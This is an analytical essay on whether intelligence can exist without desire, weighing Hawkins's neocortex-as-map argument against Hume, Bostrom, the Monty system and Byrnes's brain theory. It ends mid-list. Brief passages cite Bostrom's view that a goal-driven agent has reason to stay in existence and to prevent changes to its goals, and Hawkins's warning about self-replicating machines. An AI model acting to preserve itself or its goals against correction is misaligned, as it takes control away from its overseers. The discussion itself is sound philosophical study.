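# Can intelligence be separated from desires? The argument that the neocortex is a map, and the replies to it

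## What it means to separate intelligence from desire

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind can be intelligent without wanting anything, and the question is also a practical one in artificial intelligence. The best-known recent defender of the view that it can is Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm before he turned to brain research. Hawkins argues that intelligence is learning a model of the world, and that such a model has no more desires than a map has. If he is right, engineers could in principle build machines that understand a great deal without wanting anything. His critics reply that learning and planning may themselves need something like a motive, or that people will give the machines motives anyway.

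A navigation system could know every road in a country, including its length, which bridges flood, and how long the drive between any two towns takes at five on a Friday, without having any wish to travel. It would produce a route when a driver asked for one and otherwise do nothing. Most people will grant that such a system is possible, since most cars already have something close to it. They disagree about whether a system could know physics, medicine and human psychology as well as this one knows roads, having worked them all out for itself, and still have no desires.

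### Belief and desire

The usual starting point is David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He argued that reason can do two things. It can trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, but arithmetic by itself moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Reason can also discover causes and effects, but knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who cares about neither. In Hume's view, the motive has to come from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reasoning then directs it. This is why he called reason "the slave of the passions". The view is still widely held, and Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls it "pretty standard" in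 the philosophy of mind.

Hume thought that reason can affect desires. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it isn't, and he drops a plan once he sees that it won't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes instrumental desires, for things wanted as a means, from intrinsic desires, for things wanted for themselves. Instrumental and final goals differ in the same way. Beliefs can create and destroy instrumental goals, but on Hume's account they can do this only if the person already has a final goal.

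Hume also warned that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason. The love of life and kindness to children, for example, stir little emotion and show mainly in what people do. This helps critics of Hawkins, because a thinker who appears to be motivated by reason alone may be motivated by a calm desire to find things out.

Modern philosophers restate Hume's contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopping list and the purchases disagree, the shopper has made the mistake. If the detective's record and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the record, even though the list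 and the record could contain exactly the same words. Or suppose the road system lists a bridge as open when it is closed. If the system corrects the entry, it was treating the entry as a belief, but if it sends out a repair crew, it was treating the entry as a desire.

Sobel and Copp think the metaphor fails as a definition. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives the contrary, while a desire tends to survive and to push for change. Their counterexamples are an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes the road is dry, and a football fan who stops wanting the 49ers to do well when they lose. Smith could answer the driver example by requiring that she believe what she sees, but then he would be using belief to explain belief. This looks like a strong objection to a philosophical analysis, but it is a weaker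 objection to the rough test for machines, where the practical question is whether the system changes its entry for the bridge or the bridge itself.

Philosophers agree even less about what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Timothy Schroeder instead argues that to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his theory, something that can neither move nor feel might have desires. Read literally, the theory might also imply that a machine has no desires once its training ends, even if it still pursues goals. The broader word "motive" avoids this dispute because it covers any internal state that makes a system favour some outcomes over others and act or think accordingly.

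### Two definitions of intelligence

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, Hawkins defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, a definition that does not include wanting anything. He added that a more sophisticated model makes its owner smarter. He compared the brain's model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people see the view from a given corner or work out how far the garage is from the swimming pool. The brain uses its model to predict, act and plan. Any model produces predictions, he said, but prediction is not its goal. When a prediction fails, the owner learns where the model is wrong. If a water bottle feels hot when he expects it to feel cool, he is surprised and revises his model.

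In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the common features of existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and sends actions back. They objected to an older definition of intelligence as knowledge by asking whether a library would then be intelligent. For them, knowledge counts only when its holder can use it for some purpose. On the possibility that interests Hawkins, they wrote that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. They therefore set the case aside without arguing that it was impossible.

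Part of the dispute is only about what the word "intelligence" means. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the road system shows no intelligence until someone gives it a goal, whereas Hawkins could call it intelligent within its narrow field, provided it learned the roads itself. No experiment will decide between these definitions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that such definitions are more or less satisfactory, not simply right or wrong. Carnap had faced the same problem with "probability", which people were using for both degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, so he gave the two notions separate names.

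Chen's definition of intelligence, for example, includes a motive. Chen objects that if intelligence were just prediction, weather-forecasting systems would count as intelligent, and two people who both foresee rain would count as equally intelligent even if only one of them takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction, which requires a subject with some motivation to benefit. A follower of Hume would reply that both people understand the weather equally well, and that one of them may simply not mind getting wet.

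Even Legg and Hutter's definition supports Hawkins's critics less than they might hope, because it doesn't require an agent to have desires. In its formal version, an agent is any function that takes the history so far and returns an action, whatever goes on inside it. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, no agent can beat the rule "always guess one". That rule has no desires, and the goal is in the scoring, outside the agent. So simple a rule would fail almost everywhere else, and perhaps no agent can do well across a very wide range of environments unless something inside it works like a motive. But that is a question about mechanism, which choosing a definition doesn't settle. The same is true of what it takes to learn a good model and to plan with one.

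### Three claims that sound alike

Arguments about intelligence and desire often run together three claims:

1. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
2. Possibility: a system can be highly intelligent and have no goal at all.
3. Persistence: a system that its makers built without goals will stay without them.

The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Under this thesis, a very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis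 is about what is logically possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal might be hard in practice.

Orthogonality does not establish Possibility. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent, with some amount of intelligence and some goal. The graph has no point for a system without a goal. A car can be any colour, but it doesn't follow that a car can have no colour. Bostrom uses Hume to answer someone who thinks that enough intelligence would force a mind into certain motives. That answer requires only that beliefs don't produce motives, which doesn't show that a mind could do without motives altogether. Hume's text can support either side of that question. If causes and effects cannot concern a person who is indifferent to them, then that person has no reason to act on what he knows, and perhaps no reason to learn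 it.

Possibility does not establish Persistence, because a system that has no goals now may acquire them later. Further training may change it, or a customer may connect it to a bank account and tell it to make money. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, because if it keeps the goal, its future self will keep working towards it. A system with no goals has no such reason to stay that way, so his argument for why goals tend to last does not apply to the absence of goals.

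Reasoning itself might produce desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith holds that if someone believes she would desire something if she were rational, that belief tends to make her desire it for its own sake. If the same were true of machines, a good enough reasoner might acquire a final goal by reasoning. The encyclopedia treats the proposal as hard to evaluate, and a strict Humean would reject it.

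Orthogonality matters most if Persistence fails, because the system's intelligence then doesn't guarantee that it ends up with a decent goal. Bostrom's companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, including staying in existence.

### States, actions and rewards

Computer scientists have a notation that separates a system's model of the world from its motives. A state, s, is the situation the system is in, and an action, a, is something it can do there. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. For the road system, s might be "in Lyon with half a tank" and a might be "take the motorway south", and T gives the chance of being in Valence an hour later. The reward function R assigns each state a number for how good it is. Only R can make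 Valence better than Lyon. A policy, π(a | s), specifies what to do by giving the probability of taking each action in each state.

A common way to score a policy, which Legg and Hutter set out, is to add up the rewards it can expect while counting later ones for less:

V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps V on the same scale as the rewards. If every reward is the same number c, then V equals c for every policy. Even with a perfect T, then, a flat R makes no action better than any other, as with Hume's indifferent person. Patience also belongs with the motives, because no amount of knowledge about the world fixes what γ should be. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away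 and just over 0.004 if a hundred steps away.

The coin game shows the same split. Two fair coins give no heads, one head or two heads with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. If the player wins a dollar for each right guess, the best policy is to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the player wins a dollar for each wrong guess instead, the best policy is to guess zero or two, which earns 75 cents. The player knows the same things about the coins in both games. In this notation, Hawkins holds that intelligence is learning T, and that R comes from somewhere else.

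In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives a number (the reward signal) that measures how good the outcome was, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Legg and Hutter adopted this framework because they found the alternatives too narrow. Building a goal into an agent limits it to that goal, and explaining a goal in words requires an agent that understands language. Rewards work even on a dog. In a narrow sense the dog's goal never changes, since it is always after treats, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever trick the trainer decides to reward.

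In self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence, has the learner predict it, and adjusts the learner to shrink the error. The learner is not rewarded for any outcome in the world. While the data are fixed, it can reduce its error only by improving its prediction, so self-supervised learning differs from learning from reward in its direction of fit. This holds even if one calls the error a negative reward, as some researchers whom Chen cites do for living organisms. A predictor that can affect what it predicts can also reduce its error by making the outcome match the prediction. Chen's example is a comedian who has an idea of the perfect moment to slip and fall, then tries to make his fall match it.

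Systems can also hold goals for very different lengths of time. When a driver asks the road system for the quickest way from Lyon to Nice, the system has to favour short journeys over long ones for as long as the search lasts, so strictly speaking it has a motive while it works. This is a goal given as input: it arrives with the request, and the system drops it once it has answered. A standing goal is one that the system keeps across requests and pursues without being asked again. A road system with the standing goal of keeping traffic moving might close a junction at three in the morning on its own initiative. (Philosophers use "standing desire" for something else, a desire that is having no effect at the moment, like a wish for new skates that lies at the back of someone's mind for months.)

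Hawkins's own engineering programme needs goals. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a paper on software that applies his theory, describes a world model that lets a machine learn to manipulate objects "to achieve a variety of goals". If the model has no desires, those goals have to come from outside it, and a designer can supply a new one with each request or set one that persists across requests.

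## Hawkins's argument that the neocortex is a map without desires

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins gives a theory of how the neocortex models the world, then argues that a machine could do the same without wanting anything. He separates the model from goals because he thinks they belong to different parts of the brain. The neocortex, a sheet of tissue about 2.5 millimetres thick, makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the human brain by volume. Hawkins credits it with language, mathematics, planning and nearly everything else that people call intelligence. He attributes hunger, fear and the wish to stay alive to the structures beneath it, which he groups together as the "old brain". Many neuroscientists think this division is too sharp.

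### How a column learns a coffee cup

According to the theory, the neocortex contains about 150,000 cortical columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice. Every column is a complete modelling system, so a person has thousands of models of a familiar object such as a coffee cup.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Hawkins traced part of the theory to a thought experiment about what his finger would feel when it touched a cup. The rim feels different from the base, so to predict the sensation, his brain had to know where his fingertip was relative to the cup, not just relative to the room. That requires a coordinate system fixed to the cup, which Hawkins calls a reference frame.

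Suppose someone touches a cup in the dark with one finger. A column receives the sensation of a smooth curve, which would fit a mug, a soup can or a bowl. The finger then slides upwards, and the column receives a signal about the movement. For each candidate object, it can now infer where the finger must be and predict what it should feel there. A mug should have a rim at that height, while a can might still be smooth. When the next sensation arrives, the candidates whose predictions match it gain support and the others lose it. Learning is nearly the same operation as recognition. If the column has already learned the object but detects a new feature, such as a chip in the rim, it stores the feature at that location.

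One finger may need many touches to recognize an object. Several fingers can recognize it faster, because their columns exchange candidates over long-range connections until they agree, a process that Hawkins calls voting. *The Thousand Brains Project* gives the example of two fingers on a mug, one at the rim and one on the handle. Their columns have to agree on where the fingers are on the mug as well as on what the object is. Each column therefore also passes on where the other finger should be, given the distance between them, and a handle in the wrong place doesn't count as support for that mug. Hawkins thinks that people are conscious only of the result of the vote. Their eyes move about three times a second, and each movement brings in completely new input, yet someone looking at a bottle sees one steady bottle.

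Hawkins thinks most of the predictions happen inside single neurons. A neuron signals to others by firing a spike, but smaller spikes also run along its branches without leaving the cell. He takes these to be predictions that the cell will become active. A cell primed this way fires a few milliseconds early when its input arrives, which stops its unprimed neighbours from firing. The model changes depending on whether its predictions succeed or fail, and nothing in this process needs to be pleasant or unpleasant.

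An animal that moves does better if it knows where it is and where it last met food, danger or a mate. Mammals keep maps of their surroundings in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, using neurons that track the animal's position (place cells and grid cells). Hawkins also hypothesizes that evolution repackaged this machinery into a smaller and more general form, the column, and then made many copies of it. That would explain why the human brain could grow so quickly, and why people can learn things that evolution never prepared them for. The hypothesis also predicts that every column contains cells like grid cells. In 2021 Hawkins said that researchers were starting to find them, which is encouraging but far from showing that every column has them.

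He also holds that columns store concepts such as democracy and mathematics in reference frames, just as they store cups. This claim goes much further beyond the example of a finger touching a cup than the rest of the theory does. But the argument about desires needs something like it, because the machines people worry about would understand more than everyday objects.

### The argument in six steps

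The argument that Hawkins builds on this theory runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. In humans, the neocortex learns that model.
3. A model, like a map, has no motives of its own.
4. Human motives come from older parts of the brain.
5. Engineers can copy the way the neocortex learns without copying the older parts.
6. An intelligent machine will therefore want only what its makers put into it.

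The first premise is a choice of definition, so the other four must support the conclusion. For the third, Hawkins writes that "a map has no motivations on its own" and won't spontaneously develop ambitions, and that the same is true of the neocortex. Fridman asked him whether a system could model the world deeply and not care whether it lived or died. Hawkins said there was no question that it could, and that such a machine would be "just like a map". Fridman replied that this wasn't obvious to him.

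Hawkins supports the fourth premise by arguing that the wish to live is an old product of evolution and has little to do with intelligence. He gives the example of the hummingbirds in his backyard, which also care about their offspring. But the example shows only that an animal can have desires without human intelligence. Hawkins has to show that intelligence can exist without desires, and no animal could be an example of that, because every animal with a neocortex also has the older parts of the brain.

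Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They support Possibility, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have no goals at all. To conclude that a machine would want *only* what its makers put in, Hawkins also needs the premise that nothing else can produce a motive, including learning itself and the pursuit of the goals its makers supplied. The fourth premise is about where human motives come from, and a machine might get its motives some other way. Hawkins told Fridman that a machine won't reason from "I understand the world" to "I care to live". Hume would have agreed, but this rules out only one way a machine could acquire a motive.

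The argument is also about a particular kind of machine. *The Thousand Brains Project* presents its principles as fundamentally different from those of deep learning, the method behind current language models. So someone could accept every premise and still think that a language model has desires.

Much of this is older than the 2021 book. *On Intelligence* (2004) already separated the old brain from the new and proposed that a single learning algorithm runs throughout the neocortex. Lex Fridman, introducing an earlier episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, listed hierarchical temporal memory among the approaches that came out of that research. The detailed account of reference frames and voting columns came later. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a report of one of Hawkins's talks, says he assured the audience that artificial intelligence isn't inherently dangerous, but that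 the ability to self-replicate is. He also predicted that the reverse engineering would be finished in less than five years. Seven years later he told Fridman that it would take a few years, optimistically. The missed forecast is a reason for some caution about the fifth premise, which is a claim about what engineers can do, though it isn't evidence about whether maps have desires.

### Food, a river and tigers

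To show how the two parts of the brain work together, Hawkins imagines a conversation between them. The old brain says it is hungry and wants food. The neocortex answers that it has found two places nearby that had food in the past. The way to one follows a river, and the way to the other crosses an open field where some tigers live. The neocortex says this "calmly and without value", but the old brain associates tigers with danger. When it hears the word, it releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop whatever it was just thinking.

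In the notation of states and rewards, the neocortex supplies the transition function T and the old brain supplies the reward function R. The reward function is used twice. Hunger starts the search for food, and fear then rules out the field, which would otherwise be as good a route as the river.

The dialogue makes the division look cleaner than it can be. The neocortex presumably stores a great deal about that field, such as what grows there and how muddy it gets, yet it brought up the tigers. Perhaps the old brain had marked tigers as worth mentioning on some earlier occasion. Perhaps the neocortex runs through everything it holds about each route until something provokes a reaction, which would be slow. In both cases some process has to select which part of the map to read out, and maps don't contain one. The old brain also has to recognise a tiger in whatever the neocortex sends it,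 which takes at least a little understanding.

Another passage from the book fits the map picture less easily. In a line quoted on Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*, Hawkins describes a battle between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain usually wins, he writes, and "We eat the cake." But a map has no desires, so it can't be one side in a battle. Hawkins could answer that the wish to refuse the cake also comes from the old brain, perhaps as a wish for health or admiration, and that the neocortex only predicts what eating the cake will do. The conflict would then be between two old-brain motives, one triggered by the cake on the table and the other by a prediction about next year. This reply saves the argument, but it means giving up the flattering idea that a person who resists the cake has let her intelligence take charge.

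### What Hawkins concedes

Hawkins doesn't claim that a copy of the neocortex alone would be much use. When Fridman suggested that a machine without urgency might get lazy, Hawkins granted that one could argue it might do nothing unless somebody gave it some motivation. In the book he remarks that nobody would want to send a team of construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sun. A smart car, in his example, would learn about the world and its owner's habits, but engineers would have to tell it what matters in driving. It would never decide that it was tired of driving and wanted to do something else.

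So a useful machine needs goals. It also needs some kind of body, since on Hawkins's theory it learns by moving, although the body could be a program that moves around the internet by following links. He also wants safeguards, which he compares to the system in his car that brakes when he is about to hit something, whatever he is doing with the pedals.

Hawkins still gives the warning about self-replication that he gave in 2014. In another line quoted on Goodreads, he calls anything capable of it a potential existential threat, "especially viruses and bacteria", and says that intelligence on its own is not one. A virus copies itself without wanting to, so self-replication and intelligence can certainly exist separately. But a machine that understands computers well enough to copy its own software may have both. Hawkins would say that it still needs a reason to copy itself. He and those who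 worry about misaligned goals disagree about whether an ordinary goal could supply that reason.

According to Closer to Truth's summary of Hawkins's view, machines built on these principles would be conscious but would lack the drives of the older brain, and unplugging one would raise no concern. He claims that a conscious machine could be indifferent to its own end, so his argument doesn't depend on denying the machine an inner life.

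*Nothing to worry about in AGI* reports a conversation in which the podcaster Sam Harris pressed Hawkins on the danger of intelligent machines. Hawkins said that such a machine would be much like a smart computer, unless "we put some bad things in it". People could make bad computers, he added, just as they could make bad cars, but they don't. The post's writer replied that this makes everyone's safety depend on cultural norms, and that norms fall away. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the map argument, because if a machine wants only what people put into it, a great deal depends on those people.

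In the Thousand Brains Project's video *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins reviews the principles that the project takes from the neocortex. The chapter headings list learning through movement, structured models, a distributed architecture, continuous learning, and low power with little training data, none of which is a motive. The project's aims for 2026 are to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities.

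### The map and the surveyor

A paper map doesn't learn or answer questions. Surveyors and mapmakers chart the coast, decide what to leave out and correct mistakes in the next edition, and a reader finds two towns and traces a road between them. Since Hawkins defines intelligence in terms of *learning* a model, the neocortex ought to be more like a surveyor than a map, and surveyors have motives, such as earning a wage.

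His own theory makes this harder to dismiss. He told Fridman that people learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors, and learn a new app by touching things to see what happens. He allowed that they can learn some things from a book, but he thinks movement is the basic way. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025), which Hawkins co-wrote, cites an experiment in which kittens that had no active part in their own movement failed to develop normal vision. If learning requires movement, something has to determine which door to open next. It needn't be a desire, since a robot mower can cover a lawn by following a fixed pattern. Whether anything so simple would be enough for learning about the world at large is a separate question.

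The third premise could therefore mean either that the stored model has no motives, which hardly anyone would deny, or that the whole system that builds the model, consults it and decides where to look next has no motives. Hawkins needs the second reading, but the comparison with a map supports only the first.

### How Monty decides where to look

Hawkins's colleagues have built such a system, so his argument can be checked. They call it Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who argued that the column is the basic unit of the neocortex. Its sensor modules turn raw input, such as the view of a small patch of surface, into messages in a standard format. Learning modules, the counterparts of columns, build models from those messages and use these models to recognise objects. A motor system, which *The Thousand Brains Project* compares to the parts of the brain below the cortex,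 then moves the sensors.

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Its model of an object is a set of points, each of which has a location, an orientation of the surface there, and optional features such as colour. To recognise an object, Monty keeps a large set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an object, a rotation R and a location x on the object. When the sensor moves by v, Monty updates every hypothesis it is still considering:

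x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates, so x(new) is where the sensor should now be if the hypothesis is correct. Monty compares what it senses with what it has stored near that point and adjusts the evidence score. In the version that *The Thousand Brains Project* describes, shape contributes between −1 and 1 and features such as colour contribute between 0 and 1, so one step can change the score by anything from −1 to +2. Colour can therefore raise a hypothesis's score but never directly lower it, which lets a system that has learned only red mugs recognise a blue one.

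Monty identified 98.6 per cent of the objects correctly at rotations used in training, and 93.0 per cent at random new rotations. When the experimenters combined new rotations with noise and made every object the same blue, it identified 73.1 per cent. It learned without a reward signal. Leadholm and colleagues write that they want general-purpose models "even in the absence of rewards", although in these experiments they gave Monty each object's identity and rotation during training. The results are evidence that a system can learn a model without being rewarded, but they cover only crockery and tools, shown one at a time in empty space.

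Some of Monty's movements follow fixed rules that don't use what it has learned about objects. In training, the version that works like an eye scans each object in a spiral. In testing, it moves over the surface at random and turns back when it slips off the edge. A version that works like a finger follows prominent curves, such as the rim of a cup.

A goal state does. Each learning module contains a component that can work out where it would be most useful to look. Suppose the module's best guess is a mug and its second-best guess is a can of soup. The component lays one model over the other and chooses the point on the mug that is furthest from anything on the can:

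i* = argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖mᵢ − cⱼ‖

Here mᵢ is a point on the mug and cⱼ is a point on the can. The formula selects the mᵢ whose nearest point on the can is farthest away. If a point on the mug's wall is 2 millimetres from the can and the outside of the handle is 40, it selects the handle. The module then sends the motor system a goal state, which is a position and orientation from which the sensor would see the handle if the object is a mug. In the simulation the sensor jumps straight there. When several modules send goal states at once, the motor system uses the one with the highest confidence, which is the module's evidence for its best guess divided by the number of observations the module has received.

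### A target or a motive?

On its own, a goal state looks like just a target. It specifies a place and an angle for the sensor, which resumes normal movement after jumping there. It resembles a goal given as input, except that it comes from another part of the same system.

A command in Monty has the same form as an observation. Monty's components all exchange one kind of message, a set of features at a position. The message means that something is there when it comes from a sensor module, and that the sensor should go there when it is sent to the motor system. As with Anscombe's two lists, the direction of fit depends on how the receiver uses the content. In a system designed this way, a description becomes a command when it is sent to the motor system, so a model may need very little added to it before it starts to act.

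The rule that generates the goal states is harder to dismiss as a mere target. It stays the same from one object to the next, and whenever the evidence is strong enough to make a test worthwhile, it makes Monty choose views that would identify the object over views that wouldn't. In the broad sense, this is a motive, though a very slight one, rather like one of Hume's calm desires. The rule is also in the learning module, which represents the cortical column, and not in the motor system, so Hawkins's own project has put a small motive in the part of the brain that, according to the map argument, has none.

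A defender of Hawkins can fairly say that this motive is only about information. It gives Monty no preference for a world with mugs over a world without them. In these experiments, Monty has models of 77 household objects but none of itself, so it can't favour its own survival. Its designers can also leave the rule out, and Monty still gathers evidence by its fixed rules, but less efficiently.

The plans for later versions weaken the argument's conclusion further. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes how learning modules could pass goal states to one another to break a large task into smaller ones. At the top there might be an "innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. A module that models alertness turns this into the goal of making coffee and passes that goal to a module that models the kitchen. The kitchen module then calls on one that models the coffee machine,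 and so on until the motor system receives a goal it can carry out. The final goal comes from outside the model, as Hawkins says it must, but the modules derive the instrumental goals, and no engineer has to put in a wish to go to the kitchen. So even in a machine built to Hawkins's plan, the claim that "It will want only what its makers put into it" can hold at most for final goals.

In the 2025 experiments, Monty could do little with any goal, because the simulated objects didn't move when it touched them and it could change only its own view. The designers intend later versions to press buttons and move objects, and expect to use reinforcement learning.

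## Whether the brain keeps its model of the world apart from its motives

Hawkins puts the model of the world in the neocortex and the motives in an older brain beneath it. This is mistaken as evolutionary history. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who proposed in the 1960s that the brain evolved in three layers, from a reptile's brain at the bottom to the neocortex on top. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, a paper for psychologists, reports that introductory textbooks still carry a version of this story, although neurobiologists discredited it long ago.

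### The pallium in other animals

All vertebrates have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it develops into the neocortex, the hippocampus and some other structures. In reptiles part of it forms a cortex with three layers, compared with six in the neocortex, and in birds its cells gather in clusters. Until recently, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, most researchers thought that the neocortex came from reptilian ancestors more than 300 million years ago, and that fish and amphibians had nothing like it because their pallium seemed to deal mainly with smell. Newer studies trace the neocortex's basic connections and functions back to the earliest vertebrates.

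Brains with different layouts can still have closely related parts. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* describes a cluster of cells in the zebra finch that receives signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. These cells use some of the same genes as the cells in layer four of the mammalian neocortex, which also handle sensory input. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains that biologists still disagree about how many divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond across species. But crocodiles do have a relative of the neocortex, even though Hawkins describes them as having roughly a human brain without a proper neocortex.

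This objection weakens the map argument less than one might expect, because parts of the same age can do different jobs, as a car's engine and steering wheel do. If the first vertebrates had both a simple pallium and a simple brainstem, the pallium could have modelled the world while the brainstem supplied the motives.

The way Hawkins divides the brain is a bigger problem for his argument. His "old brain" is everything except the neocortex, so it includes the hippocampus, where by his own account mammals keep maps of their surroundings. Part of the map is therefore in the old brain, which is supposed to hold the motives.

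### Sorting the brain by what it learns

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also divides the brain into two parts but draws the line elsewhere. His "learning subsystem" consists of the parts that learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the animal early in life and becomes useful only through learning. He puts the whole cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum, the cerebellum and most of the amygdala in this group, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The other part, the "steering subsystem", is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates such things as hunger and body temperature. The steering subsystem works from birth and changes much less.

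A system can learn from scratch without being a blank slate. Engineers who build a neural network choose its size, wiring and learning rule, and set only the strengths of its connections at random. Byrnes thinks genes set up the cortex in much the same way.

The steering subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead runs for cover, because the shape is often a bird of prey. Genes can wire this reaction to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem whose detectors are innate, but not to the visual cortex, where nothing fixes in advance which cells will come to represent birds, or whether any will.

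The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem reward signals, besides producing reflexes like this one. Because these signals differ between species, similar cortices can learn very different things. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward gaining status.

Byrnes separates the innate drives behind these rewards from explicit goals. Nobody is born wanting to get out of debt, and the hypothalamus contains no concept of debt. Someone acquires that goal when learned knowledge about debt becomes connected to innate drives. So Byrnes's claim that all motives ultimately come from the steering subsystem is about their source, and many of the goals themselves could still be represented in the cortex.

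His division has critics too. In animals that have never seen anything, cells in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles, which looks like knowledge the cortex didn't have to learn. But waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and these might train the cortex in advance. Blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex's development, which fits that explanation but would also happen if the cortex merely needed the activity to grow. Byrnes says that few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch, so he doesn't have much of a consensus to appeal to.

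### How a fixed circuit can respond to a learned idea

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone presents Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk. He had already proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. He points out that these signals reward intermediate things like warmth, play and exploration because an animal that had to learn from whether it survived or had offspring would learn too late.

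His main puzzle is how such simple machinery can respond to complicated ideas. Suppose he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem presumably produced a negative signal, but it has no concept of a scientist or a professional reputation. Those concepts are somewhere in the learning subsystem, in cells that no gene could have picked out beforehand.

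Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives signals from many cells in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or goosebumps. The circuit strengthens the inputs that help it predict the reaction and weakens the rest. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits, one of which predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

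A standard rule for learning from errors does something similar. If xᵢ is the activity of cell i and wᵢ is the weight of its connection, the circuit's prediction is p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. When the actual reaction s arrives, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where η sets the speed of learning. Take a circuit that predicts wincing, and a cell that is active whenever a child hears a dentist's drill. Suppose that this cell is the only active input, that η is 0.2, and that the child always winces (s = 1). The weight goes from 0 to 0.2 on the first occasion and to 0.36 on the second, and after ten it is about 0.89. The sound now predicts the wince before anything hurts. If the child later hears the drill many times without pain, s is 0 and the weight falls again. The real circuits may well use a more complicated rule, but this one is enough to connect an inborn reaction to a sound that evolution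 never heard.

Marblestone gives laughter as an example. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A growing child learns to predict the same reaction from subtler mixtures of danger and safety, until a joke can make the child laugh.

The best evidence that the brain computes rewards from something learned comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether each note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these responses. No note is rewarding in itself, because the reward depends on the remembered song and on whether the bird is singing to a mate. The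 bird has to learn which song to copy, though the urge to copy may be inborn.

The other evidence in Asterisk is less direct. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put most of its specialised instructions there, but these regions also control breathing and temperature, which might need many cell types anyway. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and send the animal looking for company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

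### Three ways for a cortex to have a motive

A navigation system may list restaurants along with their star ratings. Those ratings are values, and they are in the map, but diners put them there. If the system then routes a hungry driver past the four-star places, it also acts on them. A cortex could have motives in any of three ways:

- It *originates* a motive if it favours some outcomes without other parts of the brain having taught it to.
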